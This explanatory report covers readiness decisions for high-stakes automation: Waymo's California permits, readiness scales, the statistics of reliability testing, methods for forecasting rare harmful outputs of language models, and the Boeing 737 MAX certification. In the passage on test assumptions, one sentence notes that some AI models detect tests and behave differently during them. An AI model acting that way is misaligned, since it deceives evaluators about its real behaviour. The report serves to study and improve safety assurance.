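# How organizations decide an automated system is ready for high-stakes deployment

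## What does it mean for an automated system to be ready?

An automated system is ready for a high-stakes use when someone with the power to refuse it has examined the evidence and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Regulators and developers make these readiness decisions before software flies an airliner, reads a medical scan, drives a car without a human or selects a military target. AI companies make them before releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Any of these decisions can come under competitive pressure to deploy sooner or more cheaply because a rival company or state may do so first.

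In August 2026, California cleared Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, to carry paying passengers in San Diego and Sacramento (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*). Two agencies had to approve the service, and each decided a different question.

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads at all. A manufacturer's application must state the operating domain, which is the set of conditions (places, weather, users, tasks) in which the system is meant to work. Engineers of self-driving cars call this the "operational design domain". The DMV issues a permit if the paperwork is complete and the agency is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. That phrase, which includes no number, is the acceptance criterion, the condition a system must meet, fixed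 before anyone judges the evidence. The DMV is the sign-off authority, a body that can withhold approval the company needs. It approved the larger territory in November 2025.

The California Public Utilities Commission approves the passenger service. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes how staff did this nine months later. They checked Waymo's passenger safety plan against a list of required contents, such as how riders find the right car and how they get help during a trip. This was the last official approval before launch, and it did not include an assessment of whether the car could handle San Diego's streets.

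San Diego's transit agency warned that Waymo cars could shut down and block streets or trolley tracks, citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. A driverless car stalled across a trolley line is a hazard, meaning a state of the system that can lead to harm. Waymo has safeguards against this, including incident response teams. The risk that remains once all safeguards are in place is called the residual risk. Commission staff asked Waymo for more detail on these procedures and accepted its answer. The transit agency could not block the deployment itself, and staff set aside its protest on the ground that road safety belongs to the DMV and that local control of driverless cars is a question for the commission's rulemaking.

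Waymo then made its own readiness decision. In early September it began gradually opening rides to the public in San Diego (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps of growing exposure, where each step depends on the results of the one before.

California also requires manufacturers seeking new permits to proceed in stages. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial service. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

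The state can also narrow a permission after granting it. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from all California freeways on November 11, 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that the construction incident caused no collision or injury. The DMV objected that such incursions kept recurring after corrective action, and Waymo must now prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to freeways. The ban did not affect riders in San Diego because Waymo had not used freeways there. It had used them in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations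 of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

### Three meanings of "mature"

Engineers and managers often call a system mature, which can mean that the technology works, that the product meets its specification, or that the residual risk is acceptable in a stated use. Only the third claim means that the system is ready for that use.

The freeway ban shows that a system can work and still be judged too risky to deploy. Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before the company offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, so the technology worked by any ordinary standard. The DMV nevertheless found the risk around roadworks unacceptable. Outsiders cannot tell whether the cars met Waymo's internal specification.

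The best-known measure of maturity, the scale of technology readiness levels, concerns the claim that the technology works. NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised the scale in 1974. It had seven levels at first and grew to nine in the 1990s, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, and the US Air Force and much of industry adopted it. The levels below follow NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

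| Level | What the developers have achieved | What they must document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principles | Peer-reviewed research behind the idea |
| 2 | Formulated an application, still speculative | Its feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Proved the critical function in analysis and experiment | Results that confirm predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | Made components work in the laboratory | Test results that match predictions, and a definition of the relevant environment |
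| 5 | Made components work in a relevant environment | Test results that match predictions, and the requirements for scaling up |
| 6 | Shown a high-fidelity prototype under critical environmental conditions | Test results that match predictions |
| 7 | Shown a prototype in the actual operational environment | Test results that match predictions |
| 8 | Qualified the finished system through test and demonstration | Test results that verify predictions |
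| 9 | Operated the finished system successfully in a real mission | Mission results |

The tests become more realistic from one level to the next, but the table doesn't cover hazards or how often the system fails. One successful mission is enough for level 9, and a system that fails on one mission in twenty has a 95 percent chance of completing its first.

The scale's main users didn't design it to settle questions of safety either. The *TRA Guide* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how agencies use the levels to decide whether to commit money to a product. The usual threshold is level 6, and preferably level 7. The guide warns that such an assessment "does not measure or assign a risk level to a project". GAO is referring mostly to risk to a program's budget, schedule and performance, and the assessment is even further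 from measuring risk to the people nearby.

A readiness level also applies only to one design in one environment. GAO cautions that "heritage technologies", its term for those that have already succeeded in operation, may face conditions in a new application that they were not qualified for. A major redesign can also lower the level. NASA's example of level 9 is the fuel cell that powered the space shuttle, but an engineer who proposed a major improvement to it would start again at level 1.

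A system can reach level 9 and still be unsafe. The shuttle had flown real missions successfully before the Challenger accident of 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The completed missions had not settled this thousandfold disagreement. Worse, officials treated them as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the seal's radius, and officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning.

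### The right specification, and a product that meets it

Safety engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that the developers built the system to its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification was the right one and, in particular, that it deals with every hazard.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the traditional order of work for a system like an autopilot. Engineers first describe the environment, which includes the aircraft, the weather, and the sensors and how they fail. They state what the autopilot must achieve, such as holding an altitude within a certain range. They look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as an uncommanded nose-down movement, and write safety requirements to eliminate or contain each one. They then validate the requirements by checking that they cover the hazards. A new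 safeguard can introduce hazards of its own (a fire suppression system can fail, for example), so the engineers repeat these steps until they find no new hazards. Once this is done, they specify how the system will work, build it and verify it. A safety case brings all of this together for whoever must decide whether the system is ready.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on critical systems for decades, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although the industry relies on fairly elementary methods such as code review and testing. They trace all the failures involved to validation and the steps that feed into it. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers did not deal with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. The claim is sweeping and rests on their reading of the record. If it is even roughly right, showing that software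 does what its designers asked leaves open the more dangerous question of whether they asked for the right thing.

Learned software makes both jobs harder. Developers train it on examples instead of writing out its behavior rule by rule, so there is no complete specification to check it against. Traditional verification also depends on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider seldom feasible for learned behavior. Safety engineers and machine-learning specialists ran into a related problem at a seminar described in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024). Safety requirements are written in terms of things like pedestrians, but a neural network processes pixels, and the participants had no established way to map one onto the other.

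An open environment makes validation difficult. A car on public roads will meet situations that nobody listed, and its software will choose an action in each of them. The seminar called verifying the safety of such decisions an unsolved challenge. General-purpose models are even harder to validate because their developers often do not know the application, and so have no defined environment on which to base a hazard analysis.

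One partial remedy is to surround a learned component with a simpler monitor, or "guard", that checks its outputs and steps in when they leave a safe range. Another is formal verification, which Troubitsyna and colleagues report applying successfully in experiments on the parts of a vehicle that plan its path. But a guard protects only against the hazards that someone thought to include, so safety still depends on validation.

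Both groups insist that safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, never of a component alone. US aviation law works this way. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. A claim that software is "ready" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the use.

### Four questions for any field

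Readiness decisions in different fields become comparable once the same four questions are put to each.

1. *What is the acceptance criterion?* It may be a failure rate, a comparison with human performance or a phrase such as "unreasonable risk". The looser the wording, the more depends on whoever interprets it.
2. *What evidence counts?* California's new rules require 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles, plus the safety case. How much a given mileage can prove is a statistical matter. Who produces the evidence matters as well, and in California much of it comes from the manufacturer.
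3. *Who signs, and who can refuse?* These may be different people, and those exposed to the risk may be neither. It helps to know whether any of them is an independent assessor, a reviewer who does not report to the people responsible for the product's schedule or sales.
4. *What happens when the system changes?* A Californian manufacturer must obtain a new DMV approval before it expands its territory. An alternative is a change control plan, approved in advance, which lists the changes a developer may make without asking again and the tests for each. Software that changes every few weeks puts either arrangement under strain, and Troubitsyna and colleagues argue that the safety case must then be kept up to date throughout the system's life.

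### When can one say that competition weakened a decision?

Three conditions must all hold to show, rather than suspect, that a company in a race cut corners. A criterion or step must have existed, someone must have dropped, narrowed or reinterpreted it, and records must tie that change to a rival or a deadline.

Feynman's history of the shuttle's main engines shows what the change can look like. NASA seems to have begun with a rule from civil aviation that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time being certified. It then applied the rule to components instead of whole engines. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, it dropped the doubling requirement and set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found a crack. Finally, although civil regulators count a cracked blade as a failure, NASA counted only a broken one. "With this definition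 no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. He allowed that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspections to catch them, but objected that nobody knew this well enough to rely on it.

NASA had a rule and loosened it in several ways. Feynman remarks that it was important to keep the number high because Challenger's flight would bring an engine very close to the limit. This suggests why NASA loosened the rule, but it is an investigator's inference, and a memo from the people who set the figure would be stronger evidence.

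Waymo's San Diego approval is a smaller example. The public normally has 20 days to protest such a filing, but commission staff allowed ten for Waymo's supplementary answers. Their published decision does not link the change to a rival or a deadline, so it does not count as a case of competitive pressure.

The link to a rival or a deadline is the hardest condition to establish. Organizations usually have to record their criteria, and often their waivers, but no procedure requires anyone to record that they were thinking about a competitor's launch date. The official reason for a change is usually technical and sometimes true, since good evidence can justify a looser rule. Timing proves little, because in a crowded industry almost every change falls close to some rival's announcement. A deadline is easier to document than pressure from a rival, but it may come from a budget or a launch window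 rather than from competition.

The records that would settle the matter are mostly internal messages and sworn testimony, which outsiders tend to see only after an accident, a lawsuit or a leak. The test will therefore miss cases in which the pressure was real but the records never became public.

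## How safe is safe enough, and how much testing would show it?

Regulators and engineers rely on five main standards of "safe enough" when they choose an acceptance criterion, and a system can pass one and fail another.

| Standard | Permits what others may forbid | Forbids what others may permit |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed failure rate | A system that does worse than a person, or that its maker could cheaply improve, if it stays under the limit | A large improvement on human performance that still misses the limit |
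| At least as good as a competent human | Frequent failures, if people fail as often | Any shortfall against people, whatever the other benefits |
| Benefit greater than risk | A dangerous system, if the alternative is worse | A fairly safe system that does very little good |
| No unreasonable risk | Failures that a reasonable person would accept | A good average that hides gross errors in some situations |
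| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | A substantial residual risk, if reducing it further would cost far too much | A small risk that the developer could cheaply remove |

Suppose a driverless car kills 20% fewer people per mile than the average driver but occasionally drives into roadworks, which a cheap sensor would prevent. The car is safer than the average driver, and its benefits probably exceed its risks, but the "reasonably practicable" rule would still require the company to fit the sensor. A regulator could also find the risk at roadworks unreasonable in itself, regardless of the company's overall crash record, as California's DMV did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

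The best-known fixed failure rate, from civil aviation, is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) did not think this requirement unreasonable, though fixed rates can look arbitrary. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, they cite a calculation that at this rate, a single critical system would give a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

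Whether an automated system is safer than people depends on which people it is compared with. Alcohol plays a part in 41 percent of fatal US crashes, according to figures in Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016). The average driver's record therefore includes drunk driving, and a sober, attentive driver is a harder benchmark for an automated car to match. Sometimes there is no human record to use as a benchmark. Littlewood and Strigini mention surgical robots that could operate where no human surgeon can, a case that can be judged only by weighing benefit against risk. The same weighing explains why armed forces often accept lower safety requirements than civil operators do. Sophisticated equipment may fail more often but still protect its users better from an enemy.

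Under the "reasonably practicable" rule in British safety law, a developer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so developers must do more as precautions get cheaper. On its own, the rule could allow a very dangerous system that nobody knew how to improve, so British regulators combine it with an upper limit on risk.

No calculation can settle which standard to use. Bloomfield and Rushby call tolerable risk a social and political question that depends on who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. They report one judgment that death by driverless car is a hundred times less tolerable than death in an accident caused by a human driver. If the public shares this judgment, a driverless car that is only as safe as a human driver is far from safe enough.

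### The arithmetic of testing

The obvious way to show that a system meets a standard is to run it and count the failures. Let *p* be the probability that one trial (a mile, an hour, a query) ends in failure. One trial goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials in a row go well with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 95 percent confidence, testers need a clean run so long that a system with failure probability *p* would manage it only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very nearly −*p*, so

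*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once, it takes about 4,700 trials in total.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show that its cars do no worse, a developer would need to drive them at least 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were 20 percent better than human drivers, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same 100 cars.

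Crashes are more common than deaths, so it takes less driving to compare a car's crash rate with that of human drivers. Showing that a car has no more reported crashes than people do takes 1.6 million crash-free miles, which is still far more than the 50,000 miles that California requires in each test phase. Completing those 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that a car crashes less often than about once every 17,000 miles, a rate some 30 times the human one. Meeting the requirement therefore doesn't establish that a car is safe, though the testing can reveal that it is unsafe. A commercial fleet can eventually drive hundreds of millions of miles, as Waymo's has, but that evidence comes too late to inform the decision that the cars are ready to deploy.

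For one failure in a billion flight hours, the formula gives three billion hours of testing, which would take a thousand aircraft flying around the clock about 340 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA worked through a stricter case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or about one in ten billion per hour. A single test copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed, and ten thousand copies running at once would need 114 years to produce one failure.

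Testing would still take too long if engineers fixed bugs as they found them. Butler and Finelli took failure data from six programs and assumed that each repair would go on reducing the failure rate at the pace of the early ones. Finding just the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. Faults that cause frequent errors show up first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

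Their own analysis assumes the tester knows nothing about the program in advance. If the program has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, its chance of surviving another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand, and it would need a billion hours without failure to have the same chance of surviving the next billion.

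A chatbot is easier to test in one respect, because identical copies of the model can answer test queries in parallel. For a failure that occurs once in a million queries, the formula gives three million test queries, and someone still has to judge all the answers. At a billion queries a day, a failure that rare would happen a thousand times daily.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the typical test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries without a failure shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about three in a thousand. At a billion queries a day, a rate of three in a thousand would produce three million failures daily.

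### What the formula assumes

These figures hold only if the trials represent real use, if they are independent of one another, and if the system stays the same throughout.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to calculate its reliability in one environment from results in another. A million miles driven on dry roads are weak evidence of how safely a self-driving car will drive in snow. Chatbot tests may also not predict behavior in use, because hostile users look for queries that testers left out, and some models detect tests and behave differently during them.

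Trials are not independent when they are too similar. A thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Cars that run the same software also share its faults, so a single event such as a power outage can stop many of them at once.

An update breaks the third assumption. A repair may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except another long run without failure. On a strict reading, every release resets the count to zero. A company that changes its driving software every few weeks will then struggle to collect 275 million miles on any one version.

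### What engineers add when testing cannot suffice

Airlines fly software that nobody has tested for a billion hours, so engineers must get their confidence from somewhere else.

One source of evidence is the developer's history. If a method of building software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes in a row give 11/12, so the next product has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. The estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers had no convincing way to measure resemblance. A good history followed by a long test without failures is better evidence than either alone, but not dramatically better. Someone who tests a system for a thousand hours and then expects it to run for a million without failure must,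 in effect, have already believed it would before the test.

How much redundancy helps depends on whether the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions run once a second and fail independently, the system's chance of failure in a given hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't fail independently, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

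Evidence suggests that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard to handle, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Rare shared failures also take too long to find by testing. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it. Separate versions make a system more reliable, but nobody can say by how much.

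The committees that wrote aviation's software guidelines looked for a way to estimate the probability of remaining errors but found none they could trust. They left out numerical requirements and described good development practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

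The safety record of airliners suggests that careful work produces reliable software, but a record of careful work cannot show in advance that a particular program is reliable. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini observed that expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong". He did not attribute this to sophistry or captured regulators. An organization can get such a probability badly wrong even when it faces no competition.

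Formal proof avoids sampling because it can establish that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Littlewood and Strigini had two objections. The first is that a proof may contain mistakes, though computer proof checkers have since greatly reduced this problem. The second, more serious objection is that a proof concerns a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proof is feasible only if engineers design the system for it from the start.

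The most practical response may be to require less reliability from the software. Guidelines for the UK nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. By the 3/*p* formula, about 30,000 trials without a failure would support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, and a laboratory can run that many.

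### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Most of these methods require engineers to understand how the software works, which is difficult with a language model. Since 2025, researchers have instead tried to get more information from each test.

An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the models they tested, measured how likely each query was to produce the bad behavior, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A model that refuses a query 999 times in 1,000 will usually pass an ordinary test on it, yet it is closer to failure than a model that always refuses.

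The forecast uses only the ten most dangerous queries in the test set. The researchers convert each query's elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They assume that the highest score among *n* queries rises linearly with the logarithm of *n*, a pattern common in the statistics of rare events. They fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

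In the main experiment, the queries were requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers fitted forecasts to between 100 and 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. Forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but some missed by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

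In a smaller, more realistic test, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote complete answers. The method correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the worst query would draw out harmful content more than half the time.

The approach needs far fewer queries than 3/*p* because it assumes a shape for the tail. Butler and Finelli distrusted such assumptions because no feasible test can check an extrapolation at its far end. Jones and colleagues checked their extrapolation over a factor of at most a thousand. They expect it to extend to billions of queries but have not shown this. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt.

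Another approach is to make failures more common, then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes building an unsafe version of a model, sampling its answers, and weighting each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This standard statistical technique is called importance sampling. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate harmful-output probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ruling out such a rate by direct testing would take 30,000 samples without a harmful output.

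The unsafe version may fail in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the unsafe version seldom produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, the few examples that turn up receive enormous weights, and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses. Instead of using a substitute model, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original and periodically shift effort toward half-finished answers that seem to be heading for failure, judging by the model's internal activity. In their experiments, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling.

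*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) takes up the old idea of designing a system so that engineers can check it. The researchers split each set of training tasks into a small part and a large part that stood in for deployment, then trained the model so that its worst risks on the large part could be forecast from the small one. Whoever has to approve such a model would better understand its risks, though the model would not necessarily be safer.

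All these methods cover only failures that someone has already defined. A tenfold error also matters a great deal when a forecast is close to the acceptance criterion.

### The case against waiting

If testing cannot prove a system safe before release, a regulator might hold it back until it is nearly perfect. Nidhi Kalra, who had calculated the 275 million miles, argued a year later that this delay could cause more deaths than it prevented. Her RAND report with David Groves, *The Enemy of Good*, compared waiting with earlier release for driverless cars.

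In the main example in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), cars 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of miles driven in the US after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators instead wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, people adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives in the short term in most of them and in the long term in all of them.

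That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Users supply those assumptions, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. If users assume that the cars start out safer than human drivers and then improve, it would be surprising if waiting led to fewer deaths.

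The argument for early release relies on cars improving as they drive, so that more cars on the road means faster progress. But in the main example, early release makes the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner, by 2035 instead of 2040. Much of the difference in lives must come from the 20-year head start in sales. A two-year delay to fix a known hazard would presumably lead to far fewer deaths than the headline figure. Some learning can also take place in simulation or with a safety driver on board.

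The weakest assumption is that someone knows the cars are 10 percent safer. Detecting a 10 percent improvement in the death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. A regulator who followed the policy could not tell such a car from one slightly worse than a human driver, and releasing the worse car early would cause additional deaths until it improved. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

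A lack of public trust could also undo the gains. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) say that people will trust driverless cars only if they are at least as safe as people expect conventional cars to be. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She concluded that the right threshold probably lies between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

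The model also counts total deaths, regardless of who dies. A car could save many passengers and kill a few more pedestrians, and the total would still improve. Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that such transfers of risk and negligent driving by the machine both matter for public acceptance, even when the net failure rate is good. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, presents the case for early deployment and a comparison with cancer drug trials, during which people also continue to die of the disease, and finds both arguments compelling. The comparison is limited because pedestrians, unlike patients in a trial, have not agreed to take part.

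Kalra and Paddock had already suggested pilot studies as a compromise between release and delay. Developers, insurers, government and consumers would share the liability, and regulators would revise the rules as results came in. People on the streets where a pilot ran would still bear risk before anyone could measure it, but there would be fewer of them than in a full release, and they would know in advance who would pay for any harm.

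## How are aircraft certified, and how did the Boeing 737 MAX pass?

An airliner needs two approvals before it carries passengers. The regulator first approves the design by issuing a type certificate, and each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for both approvals, and it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the work on its behalf.

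The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) is the most detailed account of how the aircraft passed certification. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that gathered about 600,000 pages of records.

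### From a list of failures to a probability

The main US rule on aircraft systems is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to comply. Engineers list the ways each aircraft function could be lost or go wrong, and work out how each "failure condition" would affect the aircraft, the people on board and the crew's workload. They then sort the conditions into five classes by severity. A condition's class determines how often it is allowed to happen and how rigorously the developers must build any software involved.

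| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
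| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They wanted all such failures together to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Assuming that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures, they divided this limit equally among them, which allowed each less than one occurrence per billion hours. The figure rests on rough estimates, but the FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service.

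Confirming such a low rate by testing would take billions of flight hours, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components. If two sensors each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Because components may not fail independently, the FAA treats failures that may share a cause as one failure, and it does not accept the calculations alone as proof that a design complies.

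A single failure must not cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force when the FAA approved the MAX, also advised that a single failure should not significantly reduce the crew's ability to cope.

Engineers may put a failure in a less severe class if pilots can be expected to notice it and correct it in time. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. Once specialists judge that the warning is recognizable and the workload reasonable, engineers may treat the correct response as certain. A judgment about human behavior can therefore change a failure's class and alter its permitted probability by a factor of 100 or more.

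Software has no component failure rates to put into the calculation, so developers instead follow DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA recognizes. It sets more requirements for software whose errors would have worse consequences, with 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision in the code, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

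These checks can show that software meets its specification, but they depend on the severity class being right. An engineer who classifies a failure as less severe than it is relaxes both the probability target and the rigor required of the software work.

### Who does the approving

The FAA authorizes companies to do certification work for it under a program called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing employees called "authorized representatives" act for the FAA when they judge whether a design complies. They know the aircraft well, and delegating the work to them lets FAA staff concentrate on other risks.

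But the representatives may have to delay a product that their employer wants to sell. Boeing surveyed them in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and 39 percent of those who answered perceived "undue pressure", while 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee obtained the survey from a whistleblower. In a 2020 draft survey of FAA employees, 43 percent of respondents thought that the agency delegated too much to industry.

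The MAX also had an easier route to approval than an entirely new aircraft. It was the twelfth variant of an airliner first certified in 1967, so Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate, listing 201 significant changes from the previous model. The FAA ruled in July 2012 that the aircraft as a whole had changed significantly and had to meet current rules, but the law allowed exceptions where compliance would be impractical or add little to safety.

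Boeing used one of these exceptions to avoid installing a modern crew alerting system, which shows pilots what has failed and helps them decide what to deal with first. Such systems had been common in newly certified airliners since 1982. The FAA accepted that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. The committee thought such a system might have reduced the confusion in both crashes.

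An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had followed its process for modified aircraft. The panel found that the process worked for individual changes but did not adequately cover how the changes added up, interacted or affected the crew.

### What happened to MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the new engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the aircraft more likely to pitch up in some conditions, and if the nose rises too far, the wings can stall, or lose lift. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail.

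The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an uncommanded activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". At that level, a design that depends on one reliable sensor can meet the probability limit. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have excluded the design, however reliable the sensor. Read literally, the 1988 guidance counted against the design even at the "major" level, because a major failure makes it harder for the crew to cope, but that guidance was advisory.

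The hazard class depended on how quickly pilots would react. Federal guidance assumes pilots respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". One slow reaction doesn't show how a typical crew would perform, but it was a strong reason to test more crews. Boeing instead repeated the finding in at least six internal documents on MCAS between 2015 and 2018, without changing the design to address it.

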